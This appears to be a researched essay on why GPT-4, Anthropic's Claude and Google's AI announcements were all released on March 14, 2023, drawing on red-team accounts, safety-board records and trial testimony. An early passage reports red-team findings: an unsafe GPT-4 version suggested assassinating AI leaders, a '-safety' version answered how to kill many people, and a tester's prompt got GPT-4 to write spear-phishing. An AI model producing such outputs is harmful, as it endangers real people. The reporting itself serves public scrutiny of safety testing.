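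The version he tested first would try to help with anything. When he played the part of an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version labeled "-safety", which the company expected to refuse every category of unsafe request. That version did not refuse when a tester asked how to kill as many people as possible.

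Labenz asked OpenAI whether it had "established pre-conditions" for releasing GPT-4, but OpenAI would not tell him. He still supported the launch because he thought GPT-4 would do far more good than harm. But he warned the company that it was nowhere near having the model under control, and that without advances in safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release.

Labenz then took his concerns to one of OpenAI's directors. A fellow tester he had consulted told OpenAI about their conversation. The company removed Labenz from the red team, saying it had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI. By his account, this happened weeks before ChatGPT came out, and so more than three months before the GPT-4 launch.

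Labenz's testing ended early, which limits what his account can show. OpenAI could have set conditions for release after he left, or it might already have had some that it did not want to share with an outside tester. The safeguards certainly improved, and Labenz found those in ChatGPT far more effective than the ones he had tested. He was writing a year later about a company that had removed him as a tester, but his essay also praises OpenAI at length, so resentment probably doesn't explain his criticisms.

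Labenz also reported that a prompt he had written during the red teaming still worked on the released model. It made GPT-4 carry out spear-phishing, a kind of fraud in which the attacker tailors messages to a particular victim, and it worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023. Labenz thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. If he is right, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a fault that one of its own testers had found months earlier, and it did not require every known fault to be fixed before release.

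### Did GPT-4 have to pass a test?

Altman came closest to publicly stating a condition for releasing GPT-4. At a venture capital event in January 2023, an interviewer asked him whether it would come out in the first quarter or the first half of the year. He replied that it would come out when OpenAI was "confident that we can do it safely and responsibly", according to the transcript *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023). He also said he expected OpenAI to release technology much more slowly than people would like.

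This is a condition of sorts, but Altman did not say what would make OpenAI confident, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether GPT-4 had met it. Even if he was sincere, safety may not have set the date. OpenAI might have become confident in February and then waited until March 14 for some other reason.

The launch documents are not much more specific. In the technical report, OpenAI recommended that developers follow a precautionary principle and require assurance that any model above a "safety critical threshold" is sufficiently safe, but it did not say where that threshold was or whether GPT-4 was above it. It described the release as a balance between reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from how people used the model. A company can strike that balance without requiring a model to reach any particular score before release.

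Altman told Fridman that OpenAI's attempt to align GPT-4 with what people want was far from perfect. He said the company released imperfect systems early so that it could make its mistakes "while the stakes are low". On this view, release is part of the safety work, which makes it harder to say when the work before release was complete.

OpenAI may have required only that GPT-4 be safer than the GPT-3.5 models people were already using. That would explain why the company published so many comparisons with GPT-3.5. Sutskever also mentioned GPT-4's improvement on its predecessor when Kahn asked him about the release. This standard is reasonable, but GPT-4 could have met it long before March.

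OpenAI ran the last safety test with a known date on Friday, March 10, four days before the launch, when it did internal adversarial testing on the launch version. It had already tested several similar versions. That same week, Microsoft Germany's chief technology officer said publicly that GPT-4 would come out the following week, so OpenAI had probably already scheduled the launch and was making a last check. The short gap between the test and the release therefore doesn't show that safety set the date. OpenAI could still have postponed if the check had found a serious problem, so safety may have been able to delay the launch without determining its date.

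OpenAI made its most direct claim about delay on April 5, when it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that it had "waited over 6 months to deploy" GPT-4 to better understand its capabilities, benefits and risks. OpenAI had an incentive to stress its caution, because an open letter had recently called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Still, the claim fits the evidence that a usable GPT-4 existed in August. It explains why OpenAI did not launch in the autumn, but not why it chose March 14.

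No outside body required OpenAI to set a firmer standard. In *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, the Federation of American Scientists compared the company's process with voluntary guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It found that OpenAI had done much of what NIST advised by identifying likely risks, measuring them and training the model to reduce them, but it judged the resulting controls "not robust". It also quoted ARC, which called its own testing so far insufficient, and another red-team member, Aviv Ovadya, who had concluded that red teaming alone was not enough.

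The Federation also observed that companies like OpenAI could mostly decide for themselves when a model was safe enough to release. NIST advised developers to weigh the consequences of failure regularly when deciding whether to proceed, but did not specify how often or which consequences were too serious. A developer could therefore follow the advice without writing down a standard that a model had to meet before release.

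OpenAI may have privately written down a safety standard for releasing GPT-4. If it did, the people who approved the release would most likely have a record of when GPT-4 met it. Those people possibly included the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release.

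## What part did Microsoft and the approval process play?

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board's processes in 2021, well before GPT-4, according to what Microsoft (2023) told the British government ahead of the 2023 AI safety summit. By the summit, the companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before either company put it into a product. For each review, staff wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them.

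Microsoft said the companies had put GPT-4 through this process. It did not say when this happened, which version the Deployment Safety Board examined, or what the board decided. The statement is evidence that a review took place, but not that the board approved the March 14 release.

### Who else had a say

No published account identifies which OpenAI executives made the final decision to release GPT-4, or when. By contrast, several participants in the decision to release ChatGPT have described the meeting, the doubts and who had the deciding vote.

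The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI ranked above the executives. They could dismiss the chief executive, as they did in November 2023, but did not normally approve products. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and does not manage the organization itself, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony describes fairly ordinary board practice.

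The directors did not approve ChatGPT. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had no advance notice and learned of it from screenshots on social media, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. Altman answered that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed them about the release.

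GPT-4 can't have surprised the directors in the same way, because Altman was briefing them on its features by December 2022. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors. But there is no public record of the directors voting on the March 14 release, and ChatGPT's launch shows that OpenAI could release a product without one.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. Its investment gave it the right to approve what the contract called "Major Decisions", which, according to GeekWire, included changes to OpenAI's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's examples don't include product launches, so Microsoft's formal say over a model's release seems to have come through the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft could also influence OpenAI informally, because it supplied most of the company's money and computers.

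### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and users did not know which model they were talking to, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026).

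McCauley found out by accident, when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told The New Yorker that it was "just kind of completely ignored". The commentary *OpenAI #16* by thezvi quotes the passage at length.

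Microsoft's statements about its tests in India changed over time. In February 2023, after Roose published a disturbing conversation with Bing Chat, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That may well be true of 2020, but the spokesperson left out what Microsoft was testing two years later. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* pointed to signs of a test in late 2022 that had already run into problems by November. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw later told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company eventually confirmed that they had.

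The confirmation is the strongest evidence in this episode, because Microsoft contradicted its earlier denial with nothing obvious to gain. The details are less certain. The New Yorker passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, not GPT-4. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps some people at OpenAI knew of the plan and its leaders learned only afterward that Microsoft had gone ahead. The problems Al-Sibai described may also have come from an older model, since Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India for two years.

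Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit and gave the India test as an example of OpenAI's shift from research toward products, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She was concerned that Microsoft had skipped the review, which would matter more with a more dangerous model, though she did not think this model posed a huge risk.

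The test shows that the Deployment Safety Board did not control when GPT-4 reached the public. Microsoft, one of the two companies on the board, went ahead without its approval, and nobody has reported any penalty. OpenAI may still have treated the review as binding on its own release, but that would have been a stricter rule than Microsoft had followed a few months earlier.

### What Altman told the directors in December 2022

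At a meeting in December 2022, Altman told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved several contested features of GPT-4. Toner checked and found that it had not approved most of them. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt from Hagey's book, there were three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and the Deployment Safety Board had approved one.

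Hagey and The New Yorker give similar accounts, but Toner may be the source for both, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In 2024 she had made a broader complaint that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Meyer (2024), in Fortune, took her remarks as a sign of how Altman dealt with the people who were supposed to oversee him.

This episode provides the only dates for the Deployment Safety Board's work on GPT-4. The board had begun to rule on parts of the model by December 2022, about three months before the launch, and had approved at least one. It was apparently considering features separately, so it may never have approved GPT-4 as a whole on a single day.

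The published accounts don't show whether the board approved the other two enhancements later or OpenAI left them out of the March release. If OpenAI had been waiting for those approvals and received them in early March, the approval process would explain the date rather well. But OpenAI could also have launched without the contested features, just as it held back image input on March 14.

Toner's discovery also limits what anyone could learn from the directors. If Altman's assurance was wrong in December, a director told in March that GPT-4 had passed its reviews would have had to ask for the paperwork to be sure.

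### The replies and the verdict

Altman answered the general charge of dishonesty when he testified on May 12, 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He described what had happened as misunderstandings that he felt bad about, and agreed under cross-examination that trust between him and the directors had broken down. This reply addresses his intentions but not whether the assurance he gave in December 2022 was accurate. Even an honest mistake about which features had approval would have misinformed the directors.

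OpenAI's side also called Jeremy Kolter, a safety researcher and OpenAI director, who testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak from experience about how the company had handled GPT-4.

Former director Toner testified that when she and her colleagues fired Altman, they were more concerned about his leadership and about relationships with investors than about ChatGPT's safety, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. McCauley, another former director, said they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

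The verdict left all of this unresolved. On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing. Microsoft welcomed the decision. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury did not rule on the substance, so the court neither endorsed nor rejected the testimony about India and the directors, whose reliability depends on the witnesses who gave it.

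Witnesses at the trial also described a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later model easily confused with GPT-4. McCauley accused Altman of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) does not name the model, but this appears to be the same dispute. If accurate, these accounts show that the approval process was still weak half a year after GPT-4 came out, but not that GPT-4 itself skipped a review in March.

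### GPT-4 in Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on February 7, 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the model behind Bing Chat until March 14, so many people used GPT-4 without knowing it. Mims (2023) reports in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs* that Microsoft had given more than a million people in 169 countries access to the new Bing by February 25.

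The early February release weakens the case that OpenAI launched on March 14 because GPT-4 had just become safe enough for the public. If the version released in February was already safe enough, the later date needs another explanation. If it wasn't, OpenAI and Microsoft were willing to release GPT-4 before it was ready, which makes it harder to believe that they delayed the official launch until it was.

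The Deployment Safety Board's rules support the same conclusion. Microsoft said the board had to review a model before its first release or its use in a product, and Bing Chat used GPT-4. If the companies followed that rule, the board had reviewed some version of GPT-4 by February 7. OpenAI could hardly have still been waiting for the board's approval in March, unless the board reviewed the launch version separately.

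A good counter-argument is that Bing Chat and the March release were different products. Microsoft described the model in Bing as an early version of GPT-4 that it had customized for search, and it added its own safeguards. Before the preview, it ran many rounds of red teaming on the chatbot, in addition to the work it had done on the model with OpenAI. It used classifiers and filters to stop some harmful answers from reaching users, and it gave the model standing instructions on how to behave. Bing Chat linked to the websites it drew on so that people could check its claims. Microsoft also limited the number of messages in each conversation because the chatbot's behavior tended to drift in long ones.

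OpenAI was about to give people much more freedom, letting subscribers use GPT-4 in ChatGPT for almost any kind of writing or programming and developers build their own products on it through the API. Those products would not have Microsoft's filters. A model that was acceptable inside Bing might therefore have needed to get better at refusing harmful requests on its own before OpenAI could offer it more widely, and that work could plausibly have taken five weeks.

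Safety could still have set the date, but only if OpenAI held its own release to a stricter standard than Bing Chat's and GPT-4 met that standard between early February and mid-March. There is no public evidence of either condition.

Bing Chat's behavior also makes it difficult to argue that the companies shared a high standard. Within days of the launch, it was producing conversations strange enough to make the news, including the one with Roose. The India test had given Microsoft some warning. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios that February, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the company had to test the product with people. Microsoft must have expected new problems, because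 it had planned to release Bing Chat in stages so that it could deal with them before more people got access.

OpenAI seems to have been more hesitant than Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by Lokmat Times, that OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slowly in putting OpenAI's technology into Bing. OpenAI also reportedly advised against the India test. This hesitancy gives some support to Altman's claim that OpenAI had been holding GPT-4 back.

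It is unclear how much OpenAI could have done about it. Altman testified in 2026 that if OpenAI decided not to commercialize some of its research for safety reasons, Microsoft could not commercialize it either. If the same terms applied in early 2023, OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 out of Bing but chose not to. It may have thought Microsoft's safeguards were good enough, or it may not have wanted to refuse a company that had just agreed to invest $10 billion.

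### Microsoft's calendar

On about March 9, a Thursday, Microsoft Germany's chief technology officer said that GPT-4 would appear the following week. An executive at a national subsidiary is unlikely to have helped choose the date. The plan had probably been circulating inside Microsoft for some time, so OpenAI must have settled on the week by March 9 and perhaps much earlier. The officer's remark also gave rivals a few days' public notice.

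The remark shows that OpenAI did not decide to launch GPT-4 that week in reaction to anything it learned on March 13 or 14, though it could still have moved the launch by a day or so. The remark gives no reason for the choice of week.

Microsoft's Office event on March 16 may help explain the launch date. A presentation that takes many people to prepare is harder to move than a blog post. If Microsoft wanted to show features built on GPT-4 and name the model, it needed OpenAI to announce GPT-4 first. OpenAI would then have had a deadline of March 15 or 16, and launching on Tuesday, March 14, would have given GPT-4 two days of attention before Microsoft's event.

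This explanation accounts for the particular week better than the months of safety work do. However, Microsoft did not strictly need GPT-4 to be public. It had just run Bing Chat on the model for five weeks without saying so, and it could have presented the Office features the same way. OpenAI may also have chosen its date first and Microsoft planned its event to follow, or the two companies may have agreed on both dates together. The order of events is the same in all of these cases, and no published message or participant's account shows which is right.

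The companies coordinated their announcements on March 14. Microsoft evidently knew when it could say which model Bing Chat used. This suggests that the two companies had discussed the launch date, but not that Microsoft had chosen it.

### How the partners talked about dates

In text messages from January 2023, Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed when OpenAI would begin charging for ChatGPT. Nadella raised the subject in mid-January, asking when OpenAI planned to start the paid subscription. Altman replied that it hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible after that. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI had run out of capacity and was giving users a bad experience. Then he asked Nadella, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella said sooner was best.

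Two weeks later Nadella asked how many subscribers ChatGPT had. It had none yet because legal issues had delayed charging for it. Altman told him OpenAI was serving 6 million people a day, the most it could handle, and had turned away 50 million who had tried to sign up. ChatGPT Plus launched on February 1.

OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest investor, a say in the timing of a $20 subscription, so Altman and Nadella probably also discussed when to release GPT-4. In the subscription exchange, Altman already had a date in mind and Nadella's preference happened to agree with it. The actual date then depended partly on lawyers, and the exchange does not show Microsoft giving orders. There may be no dramatic reason for March 14 either. OpenAI could similarly have set a target, checked it with Microsoft and moved it a little for practical reasons.

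OpenAI also sold GPT-4 to the public through ChatGPT Plus, so it could not have launched the model in that form before February 1, however safe it was by then. The shortage of computing capacity may have mattered after that date too, since OpenAI was still limiting subscribers' use of GPT-4 on launch day. Microsoft supplied the computers, so it could have affected the date by making more of them available in one month than in another. Nothing published so far connects a particular delivery of computers with the launch.

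Microsoft's funding also put pressure on OpenAI to sell products. Murati testified that OpenAI's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her this goal was important for securing Microsoft's continued investment. This helps explain why OpenAI wanted products on the market, but it is a weaker explanation for the March launch, because Microsoft had already agreed to the $10 billion investment in January.

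GeekWire's account of the documents includes no exchange about GPT-4 like the one about ChatGPT Plus. The exhibits are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case, and Microsoft declined to comment on them. Musk's lawyers would have had little use for an ordinary message agreeing on a Tuesday in March and could easily have left it out. But a message in which Nadella pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4 before it was ready would have strongly supported their argument that OpenAI had put Microsoft's profits ahead of its mission. The lack of such a message is slight evidence that Microsoft did not force the date, at least not in writing.

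## Why were Anthropic and Google releasing models in the same week?

OpenAI could discuss its dates with Microsoft, but Anthropic and Google made their own plans. Both had capable language models by 2022 and had mostly kept them private. ChatGPT changed that by removing Anthropic's stated reason for waiting and making Google fear for its search business.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, a few months before OpenAI finished training GPT-4. It disclosed the training in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of its beliefs and strategy published on March 8, six days before it launched Claude. Anthropic wrote that it had decided to use Claude for safety research "rather than public deployments", but had since begun deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had become smaller.

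Anthropic expected some dangers to appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods to work only on large ones. It therefore wanted to study models close to the most advanced. But it worried that this research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, so it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable and tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. Keeping Claude private let the company study an advanced model without showing competitors what was possible.

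Under this policy, the right time to release Claude depended on what other companies had already released. ChatGPT gave the public a much better chatbot than any it had before, and by March 8 Anthropic thought the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed enough to deploy Claude. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-4, so the decision did not depend on that launch.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had not released its early Claude because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, he said, Anthropic concluded that the race had started and that it could release its own. He thought the delay had probably gained the world "a few months". According to NDTV, he also called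 the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported the same remarks.

The two accounts agree on what happened but stress different motives. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote mainly about research. It also warned that competitive races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it did not give this as the reason for holding Claude back. Amodei later emphasized the arms race. By then, Anthropic had become one of OpenAI's main competitors, and the story reflected well on it. The earlier account is a little more reliable because Anthropic wrote it before anyone knew how the competition would turn out. But Anthropic also had an interest in how it presented the decision in 2023, since it was about to start selling Claude and had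 to explain why a company so worried about AI was doing so.

Amodei's "few months" is a reasonable estimate. Six to eight months passed between the spring of 2022 and ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to fine-tune and test Claude. The estimate assumes that Claude would have set off the same reaction as ChatGPT. OpenAI's own staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit, so Anthropic could hardly have known in 2022 how much attention or money it was giving up.

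### The fifteen weeks after ChatGPT

If ChatGPT removed Anthropic's reason to wait, the company could in principle have released Claude in December. It most likely took until mid-March because Anthropic needed time to prepare the infrastructure to serve the model. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Slashdot from TechCrunch's report, linked months of work on that infrastructure to being "confident we can meet customer demand".

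Anthropic was also testing Claude inside other companies' products. DuckDuckGo used it to answer search queries with summaries of Wikipedia articles, and Robin AI, a legal software company, used it to suggest new wording for contracts. Juni Learning, an online education company, compared it with competitors' models before choosing it for a tutoring chatbot. By March 14, Claude already had paying or prospective business customers, and Anthropic used the launch to invite more.

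Money is another possible reason for deploying Claude. Readers raised this in comments on *Anthropic: Core Views on AI Safety*, a copy of the March 8 statement on a forum for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about dangerous AI. One asked what deploying Claude would do besides intensify an arms race, and thought Anthropic should say so if the purpose was to pay for safety research. Others discussed whether the company needed the money. One recalled that Anthropic had begun a limited deployment about two months after its biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested.

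FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out. Judging by the dates alone, a company that started deploying its model early in 2023 could have been responding to either event. By March, Anthropic was at least not desperate for money, since Google had led a funding round for the company in February, according to *Anthropic Unveils Generative AI Chatbot Claude*. That investment may have increased the long-term pressure to earn revenue, but it made a launch in any particular week less urgent.

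Anthropic does not seem to have ever explained publicly why it released Claude on Tuesday, March 14. Its launch post gave no reason for the date. Amodei later explained why the company felt free to release Claude after ChatGPT, but not why it chose that day.

Anthropic's launch post quotes named executives at six partner companies. Anthropic would have had to ask for those quotes and agree on the wording, which probably took several days, so it is unlikely to have put the launch together that morning. It could still have moved a finished post forward or back by a day or two.

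### Was waiting a costly signal?

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that Anthropic's delay was evidence that it took safety seriously. Helen Toner, the OpenAI director who had checked Altman's claims about approvals for GPT-4, co-wrote the paper.

The paper is about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. Any company can promise to be careful, so a promise alone is weak evidence. A costly signal is a statement or action that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political support if it fails to follow through. Observers can take such a signal more seriously because a company that did not mean it would be less willing to risk that loss.

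Toner and her co-authors applied this idea to Claude. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost, which the sender pays in the future instead of the present. In their view, Anthropic accepted this cost to encourage other companies to release models responsibly, not to win a larger share of the market later. By contrast, they thought the GPT-4 system card had done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety.

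Toner sat on OpenAI's board and had no obvious interest in praising a competitor. Altman reportedly told her that the paper had harmed OpenAI. She said she had written it for an academic audience and wished she had phrased parts of it better, but she did not retract its argument.

The timing weakens this argument, though, because very few people outside Anthropic knew in 2022 that Claude existed, let alone that the company was holding it back. Anthropic had made no public promise to wait, so changing its mind would not have hurt its reputation. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers communicate good intentions, treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it. A false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch circulated among OpenAI's executives, the people whose behavior mattered most. The delay may have been sincere, but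 it failed to reassure the one competitor known to have been watching. It could work as a public signal only after Anthropic described it in March 2023, when the waiting was over.

Anthropic may also have lost less by waiting than it appears, because it almost certainly could not have run a free chatbot on ChatGPT's scale in the summer of 2022. It was a young company that needed several months to prepare its infrastructure for customers, and it may not have had the staff to build and support such a product. Even OpenAI, with Microsoft's computers, had to turn away tens of millions of people who tried to sign up for ChatGPT.

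This objection is weaker than it looks. Anthropic could have released Claude to a limited number of users, as it later did, and still attracted a lot of attention and investment. Its lack of serving capacity may also have resulted from the decision to wait, because a company that isn't planning a release has little reason to prepare for millions of users. No public evidence shows whether the decision or the lack of capacity came first.

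A more basic problem is that both the date of Claude's first training and the reason for keeping it private come from Anthropic. Inside Retail attributed both to what Anthropic "later said". Karen Hao's account of the private testing in November 2022 gives some outside support to the claim that Anthropic held back a working model, but not to its stated reason for doing so.

Anthropic probably delayed Claude deliberately, and concern about racing was probably one of the reasons. Its policy of not publicizing advanced capabilities gave it a motive, and Hao's account is consistent with a deliberate delay. The value of what it gave up was less certain at the time than Amodei's description suggests, because nobody yet knew how much a popular chatbot would be worth.

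### Google's "code red"

In December 2022, Google's senior leaders reportedly issued a "code red" to speed up the company's AI programs (Rowe, 2023, *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*). When Google announced Bard, Fortune (2023) explained that ChatGPT threatened Google's long dominance of internet search. Google asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help and planned to add chatbot features to Google Search during 2023, according to Search Engine Land.

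Google already had a language model, LaMDA, which it used to run Bard. LaMDA had caused a public controversy in 2022 when a Google engineer described it as sentient. Google had been reluctant to give the public free use of such a model because it worried about harm to society and about its reputation as a reliable source of information. After ChatGPT came out, Google also had to worry about losing users to a less reluctant competitor.

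Google announced Bard on February 6, the day before Microsoft planned to unveil its new version of Bing. Search Engine Land described the announcement as rushed. *Google unveils magic wand to draft documents as AI race tightens* (Dastin, 2023) reports that a factual error Bard made in a demonstration contributed to a $100 billion fall in Google's market value.

Google did not slow down after the embarrassment. In the week before March 14, Bloomberg reported an internal directive requiring Google to add generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to all of its biggest products "within months". VentureBeat's *Google announces new generative AI lineup* cited this report when covering the March 14 announcements. Gmail and Google Docs have billions of users between them, so Google would have been under pressure to announce AI features for them that spring whatever OpenAI did with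 GPT-4.

### Did Google time March 14 against Microsoft?

Kurian briefed reporters on Monday, March 13, the day before Google published its announcements. A Google official demonstrated a "magic wand" for Google Docs that could draft a marketing blog or a training plan and then change its tone. Google also planned tools to summarize email threads, make slides and take meeting notes. For businesses, it showed a chatbot for a fictional furniture shop that could generate a picture of a corgi on a chair and then take payment for the chair. The announcements also included partnerships with other AI companies, including the image-generation company Midjourney.

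Google can't have developed all of this in the few days after Microsoft Germany's chief technology officer said that GPT-4 was coming. But it could have chosen the announcement date in those days, since much of the package was not ready for general use. Google planned to give approved testers access to the office features gradually over the year, and Kurian declined to say what they might cost.

Reporters connected the date of Google's announcement with Microsoft's March 16 event. Dastin wrote for Reuters that Google was "taking aim at Microsoft" days before its rival's expected announcement, and called the timing a replay of February's dueling chatbot launches. EMARKETER interpreted Google's announcement the same way.

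The best reason to suspect that Google chose the date deliberately is that it had also made an announcement just before Microsoft in February. It announced Bard one day before Microsoft's search event, and its AI features for Docs and Gmail two days before Microsoft's office event. One case could easily be a coincidence, but two in just over five weeks suggest that Google wanted to announce first. The evidence is still circumstantial. Neither Dastin nor VentureBeat quoted anyone at Google on the choice of day, and Kurian described the announcements as the "culmination" of many years of work, which doesn't explain why they came that week.

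Google made its announcement before OpenAI launched GPT-4, so the launch did not prompt it. Dastin's story is timestamped 9:07 a.m. Eastern, nearly four hours before the Wayback Machine captured OpenAI's product page. OpenAI's page may have gone up before that capture, but VentureBeat's reporter wrote about Google's news while still expecting GPT-4 to appear at Microsoft's event on Thursday. The site then added a note that OpenAI had released the model that day "in a surprise announcement".

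Google could still have been trying to get ahead of GPT-4. Anyone who followed the news knew that the model might come out that week. If Google expected it on Thursday, as VentureBeat did, announcing on Tuesday would have given the company two days of attention before GPT-4 came out. In that case, OpenAI spoiled Google's plan by launching on the same day.

Another of Google's announcements probably had nothing to do with either company. Google held The Check Up, its annual health event, on March 14 (DeSalvo, 2023, *New ways we're helping people live healthier lives*) and used it to report progress on its medical model, Med-PaLM 2 (Matias and Corrado, *Our latest health AI research updates*). Companies usually set the date of an annual event well in advance, so the overlap with GPT-4's launch was most likely a coincidence.

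### Was Bard ready?

Google's employees had doubts about Bard before it opened to the public. At a company meeting that Fortune (2023) reported on March 3, staff pointed out that models like Bard were good at sounding human but bad at keeping their text accurate, and asked why Google wanted to use one for search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, who was working on Bard, answered that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion, but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like a search engine.

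In February, another employee wrote more bluntly in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Almost 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed. Employees also warned that Bard gave advice on scuba diving and on landing a plane that could lead to serious injury or death. In March, Google's AI governance lead reportedly overruled her team's risk assessment, and Google released Bard soon afterward. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation published that April, which Windows Central summarized in *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*.

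If the investigation is right, Google released Bard over the objections of people whose job was to assess its risks. No comparable report describes an OpenAI executive overruling a risk assessment to launch GPT-4 in March. The published summaries place Google's decision in March but don't give the day, so it may have come before or after GPT-4's release. The summaries are better evidence that Google was in a hurry after ChatGPT than that GPT-4 made it hurry more.

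Google opened a waitlist for Bard on March 21. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot*, described the company as scrambling to catch up with Microsoft. Thousands of people had already tested the chatbot, but Pichai still told employees that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Like Altman, he was preparing people for an imperfect product. The waitlist limited how many people would encounter its faults at once, but Google had decided that it could not wait until they were fixed to release Bard.

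### Why both rivals were ready by March

Anthropic launched Claude 104 days after ChatGPT came out, and Google opened Bard after 111 days. The similar delays make sense, since both companies already had a model but had to test it, arrange enough computing power and decide who would get access before offering it to outsiders.

Anthropic and Google also had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. OpenAI had opened an API for ChatGPT's model at the start of March, and companies such as Snap and Quizlet were already using it in their products, according to Stanford HAI. Claude and the PaLM API were meant for the same kind of customer. Anthropic and Google would have to persuade any developer who had already built a product on OpenAI's model to switch, so they could lose some business with each month they waited.

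Investors were in a hurry too. Stanford HAI described a "gold rush" in which the AI company Adept raised $350 million and the chatbot company Character AI raised $200 million. A startup could raise money more easily with a product people could try than with research alone. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the resulting competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

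Inside Retail, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. They had discussed this before the rumor about Anthropic led Altman to bring the chatbot forward in November. The March date is more specific than the "early 2023" in Roose's account. The sources are anonymous, and knowing GPT-4's actual release date may have influenced their memories. If they are right, OpenAI was considering March for GPT-4 before Google declared its code red and while Anthropic still had no plans to release Claude soon.

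ChatGPT pushed Anthropic and Google to release products at about the time OpenAI had already been considering for GPT-4. All three companies were working toward the same few weeks, so a cluster of launches in March was fairly likely, though it was much less likely that three would fall on the same Tuesday.

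## Does the shared date show that the companies were reacting to each other?

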